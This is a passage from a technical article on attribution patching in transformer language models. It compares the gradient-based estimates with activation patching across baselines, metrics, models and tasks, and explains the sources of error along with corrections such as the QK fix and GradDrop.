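| Counterfactual | The output on a matched prompt | What does the head contribute to the one difference between the prompts? | 1 |

According to Li and Janson, replacing an output deletes the information it carried and can also do damage by feeding later layers false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. Their optimal baseline is the constant vector that causes the least spoofing, found by gradient descent. For the median component, this baseline did only 11% as much damage as zeros. On this account, most of what zero ablation measures in GPT-2 small is the model's reaction to an abnormal input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the practical consequence that the extracted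 submodel had to keep more components to perform well when the removed ones were replaced with zeros rather than means.

A linear score can't capture all of these differences. Averaged over random prompts, the resample score is $(a - \mathbb{E}[b])\cdot g$, which is exactly the mean-baseline score. But Li and Janson found that for the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 33% of the effect of mean ablation and only 18% of the effect of resample ablation, so replacing activations with random samples did more damage than replacing them with their mean.

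The optimal baseline is also awkward to combine with gradient scores. The dot product is easy to compute once a researcher has the best constant for a head, but finding that constant takes an optimisation for each head, which removes much of the speed advantage. For circuits, Li and Janson point out that the best constants depend on which other components remain, so every candidate circuit would need new ones.

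A nonzero baseline also breaks the agreement between attention weights, values and output. With primes for the counterfactual run, the change in the head's weighted average is

$$Av - A'v' = (A - A')\,v + A\,(v - v') - (A - A')(v - v')$$

The first term comes from attending to different positions, the second from different information at those positions, and the third corrects for the overlap. In the running example, the swap of "Michael" for "Ashley" comes after "Jessica", so the value vector at "Jessica" is the same on both prompts. The swap can change how much a name mover copies from "Jessica" only by changing how much the head attends there. That position would therefore get a score of exactly zero if we scored the value vectors, but not if we scored the attention weights or the output.

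### The run that supplies the gradient

The gradient should come from the run the researcher would patch into, which is the clean run for noising and the counterfactual run for denoising.

The two gradients can give different scores even when neither score has any approximation error, because the other heads are in different states on the two runs. In the earlier cooperating pair, $h_1h_2$, each head scores 1 with the clean gradient and 0 with the counterfactual one. For the redundant pair, the scores are reversed. A researcher who expects redundant heads therefore has a reason to use the counterfactual gradient, but it can miss heads that have an effect only together.

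A head can also get a high denoising score by disrupting the wrong answer without supplying the right one. In Nanda's example, the counterfactual prompt swaps the names, so the right answer changes from Mary to John and the logit difference goes from $x$ to $-x$. Erasing all information about the names would bring the difference to zero, which already recovers half of the gap. With a third name, as in the "Ashley" prompt, the counterfactual run favors the wrong answer less, so there is less to disrupt.

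### The metric

To compute each head's gradient, backpropagation starts with the derivative of the metric with respect to the output logits and works back through the layers. For a logit difference, that derivative is 1 for the right name, −1 for the wrong name and 0 for every other token, whatever the model predicts. The metric is therefore linear in the logits and adds no curvature, but the layers between the head and the logits still do.

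The log-probability of the right token behaves differently. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, then for the correct token $c$

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_c} = 1 - p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_k} = -p_k \quad (k \neq c)$$

As the model becomes certain, these derivatives and the scores all go to zero. Suppose that "Jessica" and "Michael" are the only plausible tokens, the logit difference is 3.5, and patching a head lowers it to 2.3 along a straight line. The logit-difference score equals the actual drop of 1.2. The probability of "Jessica" is 0.97, so the log-probability score is $1.2 \times 0.029 = 0.035$. The log-probability actually falls by 0.066, so the score misses nearly half of the effect solely because of the choice of metric.

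With only two plausible tokens, the factor $1 - p_c$ is the same for every head, so the ranking on that prompt doesn't change. Averaging over prompts does change the ranking, because prompts on which the model is confident count for very little. Log-probabilities also respond to irrelevant tokens. In Nanda's example, the model is certain of "Rome", so anything that lowers the "Rome" logit raises the log-probability of "Paris", even if it has nothing to do with Paris.

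KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, fails completely on the clean run. Suppose the metric is the divergence of the model's output $p$ from its clean output $p^{\text{clean}}$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p\big) = p_k - p_k^{\text{clean}}$$

This is zero for every token when the head has its clean output, so every head scores zero with every baseline. The divergence is at its minimum there, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. The same applies to any smooth measure of distance from the original output, including the kind that Li and Janson use to define importance. To use such a metric, a researcher has to take the gradient somewhere else, for instance on the counterfactual run.

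### Adding up positions and prompts

To predict the effect of patching a head at all positions at once, we add its scores from each position, keeping their signs. If we took absolute values first, effects that raise the metric at one position and lower it at another would add up instead of cancelling. We can also add the scores of heads in the same layer to get the linear estimate for patching those heads together. Nanda warns that this fails for heads in different layers. The earlier head's score already includes its effect through the later head, so the sum counts some of the influence twice.

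Researchers average a head's scores over prompts using either the signed scores or their absolute values. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists both. The signed average estimates the average effect of ablation. If a head scores 0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, its signed average is 0 and its absolute average is 0.5.

When the metric is the training loss and the model is at a minimum of that loss, every head has a signed average of zero over the training data, however important the head is. This is because scaling a head's output by a gate is the same as scaling its output matrix $W_O$, and no small change to $W_O$ improves the loss at a minimum, so the derivative with respect to the gate averages to zero. Michel and colleagues called the absolute value "crucial" for keeping positive and negative examples from cancelling.

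Cancellation can be useful when the metric is a logit difference on a chosen task. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found a constant preference for "John" over "Mary" worth about 1 logit, a third of the typical difference on the task. A head that always favours "John" gets a positive score when John is the answer and a negative one when Mary is. Averaging over both kinds of prompt removes this preference from the signed score but not from the absolute one. Noise doesn't average out of the absolute score either, so a head with no consistent role whose scores vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ still gets about $0.8\sigma$, by the same formula that Molchanov and colleagues used to argue for absolute values.

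The score also depends on when the absolute value is taken. Michel and colleagues sum over positions, take the absolute value for each example and then average. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same formula, but its code sums over the examples in each mini-batch to produce one number per batch. If the absolute value comes after that sum, examples with opposite signs cancel within a batch and the score depends on the batch size.

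Michel and colleagues also followed Molchanov and colleagues in dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, because raw scores vary in scale with depth. Twelve equally important heads in a layer then all score $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$, whether removing one of them would ruin the output or hardly change it. The division is reasonable as a pruning heuristic, but a normalised score no longer estimates the size of a head's effect, so it isn't suitable for comparing heads from different layers in a circuit.

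### The procedure and its cost

For a noising estimate with a counterfactual baseline, the procedure is:

1. Choose matched prompts and a metric, such as a logit difference.
2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save every head's output at every position.
3. Run it on the clean prompt, save the same outputs and compute the metric.
4. Backpropagate from the metric and save its gradient at every head output.
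5. For each head and position, subtract the counterfactual output from the clean one and take the dot product with the gradient.
6. Add the results over positions, average over prompts and rank the heads.
7. Patch the highest-ranked heads to check their effects.

A zero baseline makes step 2 unnecessary. A mean baseline needs its own runs over a reference set, but only once. A denoising estimate uses gradients from the counterfactual run instead. Nanda regards the score as a way to generate hypotheses, so underrating a head is worse than overrating it. Step 7 exposes an overrated head with one run, but an underrated head may never get tested.

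A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. Scoring them all takes two passes per prompt with a zero baseline, one forward and one backward, and three with a counterfactual baseline. Patching takes 1,024 forward passes, plus the two runs that supply the outputs and the original metric. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the three passes with a counterfactual baseline are equivalent to about four forward passes. By that estimate, patching takes roughly 250 times as much computation as scoring with a counterfactual baseline.

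A researcher studying whole heads on a few prompts often has little reason to accept an approximation. At ten passes per second, 1,024 forward passes on a short prompt take under two minutes, and the researcher can patch different heads in different rows of one batch. Sun and colleagues use exact interventions for heads in their weight-swapping method and keep the first-order estimate for individual neurons, which are far more numerous.

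The saving grows with the number of interventions. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, patching every head takes about a million forward passes, while the score takes 3,000 passes. Splitting the effects by position multiplies the number of patching runs by the prompt length, but the score needs no extra passes. Nanda calculated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, on a 100-token prompt. He called such comparisons "somewhat unfair" because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then split only the important heads by position.

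Connections between heads, which circuit researchers call edges, are even more numerous. The 32-layer model has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair has three connections, because the earlier head can affect the later one's queries, keys or values, so there are about 1.5 million connections in total. Patching them individually would take a forward pass each. The linear estimate for a connection is the dot product of the change in the earlier head's output and the gradient at the relevant input of the later head. The same three passes supply both vectors for every connection.

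## How accurately does the score predict the effect of patching a head?

A method's scores can be accurate in that they match the size of each head's effect, rank all the heads correctly, or identify the few heads with the largest effects. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another. If every score were half the true effect, the sizes would be wrong but the ranking and the top heads would be right. If a method identified the ten most influential heads in GPT-2 small but ranked the other 134 at random, its ranking of all the heads would correlate poorly with the ranking from patching, although a researcher searching for a circuit would lose very little.

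### Early comparisons

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. He concluded that attribution patching is a decent approximation for "small" activations, such as head outputs, and a bad one for "big" activations, such as the whole residual stream at a position. He called the project incomplete and said he would have liked much more data.

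Later measurements support his conclusion. Zhang and Wang patched several kinds of activation and computed the relative error of the linear estimate for each. In Pythia-410M, an open research model, the median error was 4.1% for head outputs and 45.4% for the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the figures were 5.1% and 42.1%.

The error also depends on whether the change still has to pass through a nonlinearity right next to it, as well as on size. An MLP neuron is a single number, yet the median error for neurons in Pythia-410M was 35.2% when they were patched before the activation function and 4.3% when they were patched after it. A head's output has the advantage of coming after the head's own softmax.

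In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) reported much weaker agreement. They estimated the effects of connections between components rather than of whole heads. They tested this on the Docstring task, in which a four-layer transformer without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function. The model is small enough that every connection can be patched. When they plotted the estimates against the patching effects, $R^2$ was 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to suggest that the linear estimate makes effects look twice as large as they are.

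The slope alone doesn't support that reading. In a least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations:

$$0.531 \approx 0.52 \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{effect}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}$$

The ratio is therefore about 1.02, so the scores and the effects are spread out almost equally. The slope is below 1 because the agreement is noisy. If we predicted scores from effects instead, the slope would be $0.27/0.531 \approx 0.51$, and the same argument would lead to the opposite conclusion, that the estimate understates effects by half.

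Both slopes are still useful for prediction. On average, connections with high scores have about half the effect that their scores predict, so a shortlist chosen by score will include some connections with much smaller effects than predicted. Some important connections will also rank too low, because connections with large effects have scores that average about half those effects.

Syed and colleagues had separate evidence that the score overestimates the effect for a few connections with extreme scores. When they gradually moved the activation for one of these connections from its clean to its counterfactual value, the metric followed a concave curve, so the slope at the clean value predicted too large a change. The other outliers they examined behaved the same way, but these cases don't imply a general bias.

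Despite the weak correlation, the scores were good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues compared them with ACDC, a slower search that patches connections and removes the unimportant ones, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. The linear scores recovered the published circuit better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence as its metric. On the indirect-object task, only six connections outside the published circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. A method can apparently separate important connections from unimportant ones without estimating their effects well. However, this comparison measures agreement with circuits found by hand, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect.

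### The cost of finding the top heads

Kramár and colleagues asked how much computation the estimate saves a researcher who plans to check the results. They tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and used the negative log-probability of the correct token as the metric. For each head, they estimated separate effects for the query, key, value and output vectors at every token position.

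Their measure is the "cost of verified recall", which they count in forward passes. Suppose we want the three vectors with the largest effects. We compute all the estimates, which takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, and then patch the vectors one at a time in order of their estimates, using one forward pass each. If the true top three rank 1st, 2nd and 40th by estimate, we have to patch 40 vectors, for a total of about 44 forward passes. With a perfect ordering, three patches would be enough.

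Overrating a vector adds only one forward pass to the search, but badly underrating a top vector can add thousands. A single badly underrated vector therefore determines how many passes it takes to find all the top vectors, so Kramár and colleagues also measured how many it takes to find 90% of them.

Across their experiments, attribution patching was clearly more efficient than several methods that search by intervention alone. One of these methods patched vectors in random order. Another patched random subsets and inferred each vector's effect from the averages. Others patched fixed groups first and then searched the groups with large effects.

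Some estimates were also badly wrong. On a prompt about a city and its country, the worst misses were mostly queries and keys, whose effects pass through a softmax. Scoring only head outputs doesn't require those estimates. Kramár and colleagues proposed corrections for the misses. Judging by the compute needed to reach a 90% target, only a small minority of the top vectors still ranked far too low afterward.

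Matched prompts might be an unusually easy case, because they change one detail and leave most of the model's activity unchanged. To test this, Kramár and colleagues paired two unrelated texts. The clean prompt was about someone's worry that a festival might suffer, and the replacement activations came from a sentence fragment about rules and regulations. The estimates were only somewhat less effective at finding the top vectors. They called this tentative evidence that the method doesn't need a clean circuit or a precise control. The test used only one pair of prompts, which they chose partly because the smallest model already predicted both well.

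They also ran the indirect-object task on 120 prompt pairs built from six names, and the method still performed well. They defined a vector's effect by averaging over prompts and then taking the absolute value, but for the estimates they took absolute values before averaging. A head whose effects cancel across prompts can therefore get a high estimate. They accepted these false alarms because checking removes them, whereas averaging signed estimates could hide an important vector if imprecise estimates cancelled out.

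Kramár and colleagues reported results on order and recovery. They did not measure how close the estimates were to the true effects, or how common false alarms were, because checking reveals the true effects anyway.

### Errors on the most influential heads

Zhang and Wang measured that error in 2026 for attention heads in six models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. They used three kinds of prompt: the indirect-object task, Greater-Than, and prompts that asked for facts. A typical Greater-Than prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They made the counterfactual prompts by swapping a name in the indirect-object task and by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one in the other two. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token.

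They took the five heads with the largest patching effects, averaged the absolute errors of their scores, and divided by the range of effects over all heads:

$$\text{top-5 relative error} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top 5}} |s_h - \Delta_h|}{\max_h \Delta_h - \min_h \Delta_h}$$

Here $s_h$ is the attribution-patching estimate for head $h$ and $\Delta_h$ its measured effect. The table gives the errors before any correction.

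| Model | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The lowest figure, 7.4%, is doubtful. Zhang and Wang give no results for most other methods in that setting because Gemma's tokenizer splits two-digit numbers into several tokens, and it isn't clear why this problem wouldn't affect the 7.4% figure too. Without that figure, the results range from 15% to 69%.

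These errors can be compared with those of a useless method that gives every head a score of zero. If the five largest effects were 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the smallest effect of any head were 0, that method would have an average error of 0.5 and a top-5 relative error of 50%. An error of 50% to 69% on factual prompts could therefore mean that the scores carry almost no information about the size of the largest effects. An error of 15% to 22% on the indirect-object task is clearly better, but still too large to report a score as if it were a measured effect.

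The error depends much more on the task than on the size of the model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but nearly the same error on indirect-object prompts. The smallest error on factual prompts is larger than the largest error on indirect-object prompts.

Factual recall may not be the cause, because the method of making counterfactual prompts changed along with the task. A random token at a fixed position may be unrelated to the fact being recalled. In a separate check on Gemma-2-2B, however, the median error over all heads was lower with random tokens (7.4%) than with activations from other prompts (16.1%), so the effect of random replacement is not always harder to approximate, at least for a typical head.

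The score is much more accurate for typical heads than for influential ones. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median relative error across all head-prompt pairs was 4.1%, while the top-5 error was 68.7%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is relative to the head's own effect and the second to the range over all heads. But the contrast fits the earlier analysis of step size. Patching most heads changes the later layers very little, and the metric is nearly linear over such small changes. Heads with large effects often change the later layers enough for the metric to curve. An average over all heads can therefore make the score look very accurate even when it is inaccurate for the most influential heads.

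### Rank order and the top of the list

A researcher who only needs to rank the heads can tolerate large errors in the predicted size of each effect. Zhang and Wang used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the score ranks heads. $\tau$ is the share of head pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a random order gives about 0.

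They also measured how many of the top five heads by patching were in the top five by score, and did the same for the top ten. The overlaps appear to be averages over prompts, because a single pair of top-five lists could only give a multiple of 20%. The table is sorted by the top-5 overlap.

| Model and task | Kendall's $\tau$ | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.57 | 87.6% | 93.2% |
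| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 0.65 | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 0.35 | 81.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 0.41 | 77.6% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 0.58 | 74.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 0.69 | 69.5% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 0.72 | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | – | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | – | 31.3% | 29.8% |

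All the overlaps are far above chance. Ten heads chosen at random from the 144 in GPT-2 small would include 7% of the true top ten on average. But the rank correlation predicts the overlaps poorly. Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts has the highest correlation in the table (0.72), so the score orders 86% of all pairs of heads correctly, but on an average prompt it finds fewer than half of the top five. Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task has the lowest correlation, and there the score finds about four of the top five.

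One reason is that nearly all the pairs involve unimportant heads. Pythia-410M's 384 heads form 73,536 pairs, of which only 190 are within the top 20. The order of the 200th and 300th heads affects $\tau$ as much as the order of the first and tenth. The top-5 relative error predicts the overlap much better. When we sort the nine settings by that error, the top-5 overlap falls almost steadily from about 87% to 31%.

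The other reason is that Zhang and Wang computed $\tau$ from scores averaged over prompts. Averaging first also makes the top of the list more accurate. On a standard ranking metric that gives the most weight to the first places and has a maximum of 1, the averaged scores reached the maximum for the top five heads in five of the seven settings where they reported it, including Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts. Researchers can apparently use the scores to identify the top heads over a whole set of factual prompts, even though the scores identify fewer than half of them on a single prompt. This makes the scores more useful for learning which heads matter for a task in general than for explaining a single output.

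GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task is one of the cases where the score is most accurate. In a ranking from 50 prompts, Zhang and Wang found that the score recovered 19 of the top 20 heads and 25 of the top 26, but only 8 of the top 10.

One of the heads it missed there is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero). Patching this head had an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest in the model, but its score was 0.174, too low by a factor of 4.4, and ranked 27th. A researcher who kept only the 26 highest-scoring heads, the number in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, would have just missed it. Patching heads in order of their scores would have found it on the 27th patch instead of the 7th.

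Two of Zhang and Wang's results for this model are hard to reconcile. Their analysis of averaged scores gives a perfect value for the top ten on the same task, but the list is missing two of the ten. Differences in how they sampled or averaged the prompts may explain this. The gap between L4H11's score and its measured effect still shows how wrong the score can be about one important head, even when the list as a whole is good.

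### Baseline, metric and direction

Most of these comparisons use a counterfactual prompt, but a plain gradient-times-activation score uses a baseline of zero. Zhang and Wang compared the median errors from patching heads with zeros and with outputs from other prompts.

| Model and prompts | Zero baseline | Output from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 13.2% | 4.9% |
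| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, separate check | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 13.8% | 12.8% |

Zero baselines gave a larger error than counterfactual prompts in four of the five cases. The difference was usually small, but in GPT-2 small it was almost threefold. Results with counterfactual prompts therefore probably make the plain score look somewhat more accurate than it is, although Pythia-410M is an exception. These errors are medians over all heads, so they don't show how the baseline affects the error for the few heads with the largest effects.

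The choice of metric seems to matter less. Zhang and Wang tried five metrics on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 33% for the raw logit, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log-probability, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. This order is expected because the log-probability adds curvature of its own. Kramár and colleagues also compared three metrics in Pythia-12B and found that the choice made little difference. Neither result covers prompts where the model gives its answer a probability close to 1, which makes the gradients of the log-probability very small.

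The direction of the swap made a clearer difference. Kramár and colleagues ran most of their experiments with noising. When they used denoising on the indirect-object prompts in Pythia-12B, the corrected version of their method ranked vectors notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Nanda introduced attribution patching with denoising, so the good results from noising may not apply to the method in its original form.

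### Ranking single heads is not choosing a set

All the comparisons so far patch one head, or one part of a head, at a time. Pruning a model, or showing that a circuit works without the rest of the network, requires removing many heads together. Even a perfect ranking of heads by their individual effects doesn't determine which ones can be removed together.

The second-order expansion that connected the score with joint-path integration also shows why. Write $\Delta_i$ for the effect of removing head $i$ alone and $G_{ij}$ for the interaction between heads $i$ and $j$. The effect of removing a whole set $S$ is approximately

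$$\Delta_S \approx \sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i \;-\; \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j\in S}} G_{ij}$$

A set of 50 heads has 50 single effects and 1,225 pairwise interactions, and the ranking contains no information about the interactions. Because of these interactions, the effect of removing two heads together can differ from the sum of their single effects. For example, removing both heads lowers the output by 1 for both the redundant pair $h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2$ and the cooperating pair $h_1h_2$, but the single effects add up to 0 for the redundant pair and 2 for the cooperating pair.

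Zhang and Wang limit their results to heads patched independently for this reason, and note that the number of calculations needed to measure all the interactions grows with the square of the number of heads. Kramár and colleagues had the same problem with their method of patching random subsets, which assumes that effects add up. In a simple model of interactions, the method's error for a vector is the fraction of vectors in each subset multiplied by the sum of that vector's interactions with all the others. They used subsets of 1% and 3%, after finding early on that larger ones consistently did worse. Interactions could explain this pattern, but so could the extra noise from patching more vectors at a time.

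Pruning methods often address this problem by recomputing the scores as they remove heads. Guo and Sheridan's *Greedy-Gnorm* does so after every removal, with its own gradient-based score. In the redundant pair, both heads score 0 at first, so a researcher who ranks them only once would delete both and destroy the output. Recomputing after the first deletion gives the remaining head a score of 1, because the metric now depends on that head alone. In the cooperating pair, deleting the first head lowers the second head's score from 1 to 0, because the second has no effect without the first.

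Recomputing gradient scores after each removal also takes little compute. Removing 50 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes per prompt, equivalent to about 150 forward passes. Direct ablation would take 5,975 forward passes, because we would have to test all the remaining heads at every step.

But removing heads one at a time doesn't guarantee the best set, even if every score is exact. Suppose we want to delete two heads from a model that contains the cooperating pair, whose joint removal raises the loss by 1, and two independent heads, which each raise it by 0.7 when removed. The independent heads have the lower scores, so the procedure deletes them both, raising the loss by 1.4. Deleting the cooperating pair would have raised it by only 1.

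The pruning results of Michel and colleagues are weak evidence about how well the score predicts the effects of single heads, because choosing a set of heads to prune is a separate task.

### Conditions for a reliable ranking

Kramár and colleagues recommend gradient estimates for small components, such as heads and neurons, and ordinary patching for whole layers. They think this advice is best supported for focused prompts, single components and the loss on the clean prompt's next token, and they advise caution outside those conditions. They would skip the checking step only in some cases where neither missed components nor false alarms matter much.

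In Zhang and Wang's measurements, the score ranked heads most reliably on the indirect-object task, where the counterfactual prompt differs by a name and the researcher patches one head at a time into the clean run. Averaging over dozens of prompts improves the ranking considerably. Under those conditions, a shortlist somewhat longer than the researcher expects to need will usually contain most of the important heads. On single factual prompts, the top of the ranking is often wrong. Even in the best settings, the researcher has to run the intervention to find the size of an effect or the effect of removing several heads together.

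## Why are some influential heads scored near zero, and others too high?

The score for head L4H11 in GPT-2 small was less than a quarter of the head's measured effect. An error like that occurs only if the metric is nonlinear somewhere between the head's actual output and its baseline. In a transformer, the nonlinearity comes from the softmax in later attention heads, the normalisation layers and the activation functions in the MLPs. If a head helps the answer by one route and hurts it by another, small errors from these sources can add up to a large one. A better approximation can't solve every problem, because other parts of the model may compensate for a missing head, and then patching shows a small effect too.

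### Saturated attention

Suppose a head attends to two positions, and its attention logit for the first is 6 higher than for the second. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.998. On the counterfactual prompt, a different query puts the first logit 2 below the second and lowers the weight to 0.119. Patching in that query would move 0.88 of the head's attention to the second position.

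The gradient predicts almost no change in the weight $A$. With two positions, the derivative of $A$ with respect to the gap between the logits is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.0025 here. The gap changes by 8, so the predicted change in $A$ is 0.02, about 2% of the actual change.

The gradient can also greatly overestimate the effect. If the two logits start equal, the weight is 0.5 and the slope is at its maximum of 0.25. If their difference then changes by 8, the linear estimate is a shift of 2, but the weight can't rise or fall by more than 0.5.

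Saturation probably explains many of the queries and keys that Kramár and colleagues found ranked far too low on the city prompt, because replacing them changed the attention weights a lot. Their repair, the QK fix, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For the query at position $i$, the corrected score is

$$s^{Q}_i = \sum_j \big(A_{ij} - A^{\text{patch}}_{ij}\big)\,c_{ij}$$

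Here $A^{\text{patch}}_{ij}$ are the weights that the counterfactual query produces with the clean keys, and $c_{ij}$ is still the rate at which the metric rises as the head puts more weight on position $j$. If $c$ is 2 for the first position in the example and 0 for the second, the corrected score is $0.88 \times 2 = 1.76$, while the plain gradient gives 0.04.

Keys take more work, because every later query is compared with the key at position $t$. Recomputing all the affected weights separately for each key would take computation that grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by noting that a change to one logit leaves the other weights in the same proportions. The new weight at $t$ therefore determines all the rest, and the corrected score is

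$$s^{K}_t = \sum_i \frac{A_{it} - A^{\text{patch}}_{it}}{1 - A_{it}}\,(c_{it} - \bar c_i), \qquad \bar c_i = \sum_j A_{ij}c_{ij}$$

The computation now grows with the square of the prompt length, as it does for attention itself. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes. On the city prompt, this fix produced most of the improvement in the ranking of attention vectors.

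A head's output is less exposed to saturation because it comes after the head's own softmax. But later heads compute their queries and keys from the residual stream, and their softmaxes may be saturated.

The name movers' average attention on the right name is 0.59. At that weight the slope $A(1-A)$ is 0.24, close to its maximum, so small changes that the S-inhibition heads make to the name movers' queries affect the gradient-based score. If the weight were 0.99, the slope would be 0.01, and the S-inhibition heads would score almost nothing through those queries, even if removing them would redirect the name movers completely.

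The QK fix doesn't correct such a score because it recomputes only the softmax that directly follows a query or key, while a head's output can feed the softmaxes of dozens of later heads. A full correction would have to recompute each of those softmaxes for each earlier head, which requires a calculation for each connection between heads. Kramár and colleagues discuss how to extend their corrections to connections, but they tested the corrections only on single components.

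L4H11 may be an example of this, since it is an early head and its influence can pass through many later softmaxes. However, Zhang and Wang did not trace its error to any particular softmax.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, so that patching the head has an effect of 0.2. The indirect route passes through more nonlinear steps, so the gradient estimate is more likely to be wrong for that part. If it overstates the indirect part by 25%, giving −1.0, the head's score is 0. If it understates the indirect part by 25%, giving −0.6, the score is 0.4, twice the true effect.

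Let $R$ be the direct effect divided by the total effect ($R = 5$ in the example). The indirect effect is then $-(R-1)$ times the total, so overestimating its size by a fraction $1/(R-1)$ is enough to bring the score to zero and hide the head.

Kramár and colleagues measured this ratio for the three MLP neurons with the most serious underestimates on the city prompt. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Errors of 23% and 9% in their indirect parts would be enough to produce the underestimates. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains its low score, effects along different indirect routes must have cancelled each other.

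Their repair is called GradDrop. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes every score again, and combines the results:

$$s^{\text{GD}} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|s^{(\ell)}\big|$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $s^{(\ell)}$ is the score with layer $\ell$ blocked. The sum has $L$ terms but the divisor is $L-1$, because blocking the head's own layer always gives a score of zero.

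In the example with a score of 0, suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through layer 9. Blocking layer 9 leaves only the direct effect, so that term is 1.0. The other 11 terms are 0, so GradDrop gives $1.0/11 = 0.09$. This is less than half of the true effect, but it lifts the head from the bottom of the list, so a researcher may then patch it and find the real value. If only one layer causes the cancellation, the correction is weaker in deeper models. In a model with 36 layers, such as Pythia-12B, the same head would get 0.03.

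GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results, and it discards the sign of the effect. Kramár and colleagues argue that it will rarely inflate a score by more than a factor of three, because that would require a lot of cancellation between routes. In their experiments, it either reduced the number of missed components or left it unchanged.

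Correcting for cancellation helps less when researchers average over prompts. Cancellation depends on the exact sizes of two opposing effects, which vary from prompt to prompt, so a component that scores near zero on one prompt usually scores higher on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both fixes for a single pair of prompts, but only the QK fix for attention vectors over many prompts.

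Zhang and Wang tested their own implementation of the two repairs on attention heads in Pythia-410M, and the median error fell from 4.4% to 2.9%. But they describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradient from components whose activation region changes, and they list it as needing no more compute than ordinary attribution patching. The original GradDrop blocks each layer in turn and needs many times more compute. Their result may therefore be weak evidence of how well the original would do on heads.

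### Normalisation

Before the final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, a normalisation layer divides the stream by a measure of its size. Doubling the stream doubles the divisor too, so the logits stay the same. If $r$ is the final residual stream at the last position and $M$ the metric, then $M(cr) = M(r)$ for any positive number $c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

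$$r\cdot\nabla M(r) = 0$$

The stream is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to it, $r = \sum_k o_k$, where the $o_k$ include the token's starting vector and the outputs of all heads and MLPs. Therefore

$$\sum_k o_k\cdot\nabla M(r) = 0$$

Each term is one component's score for its direct route to the logits, with a zero baseline. The terms add up to zero however strongly the model favours the right answer, so if some heads have positive direct scores, other components must have negative ones. In practice the sum is only almost zero, because normalisation layers add a tiny constant to the divisor. With a counterfactual baseline, the terms needn't add up to zero, because the differences between the two runs don't add up to $r$.

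In a small example, the residual stream has two entries. One head writes (3, 0) and an MLP writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4) and its norm is 5. The metric is the first entry divided by the norm, or 3/5 = 0.6.

| Component | Score | Score with fixed divisor | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, (3, 0) | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MLP, (0, 4) | −0.384 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

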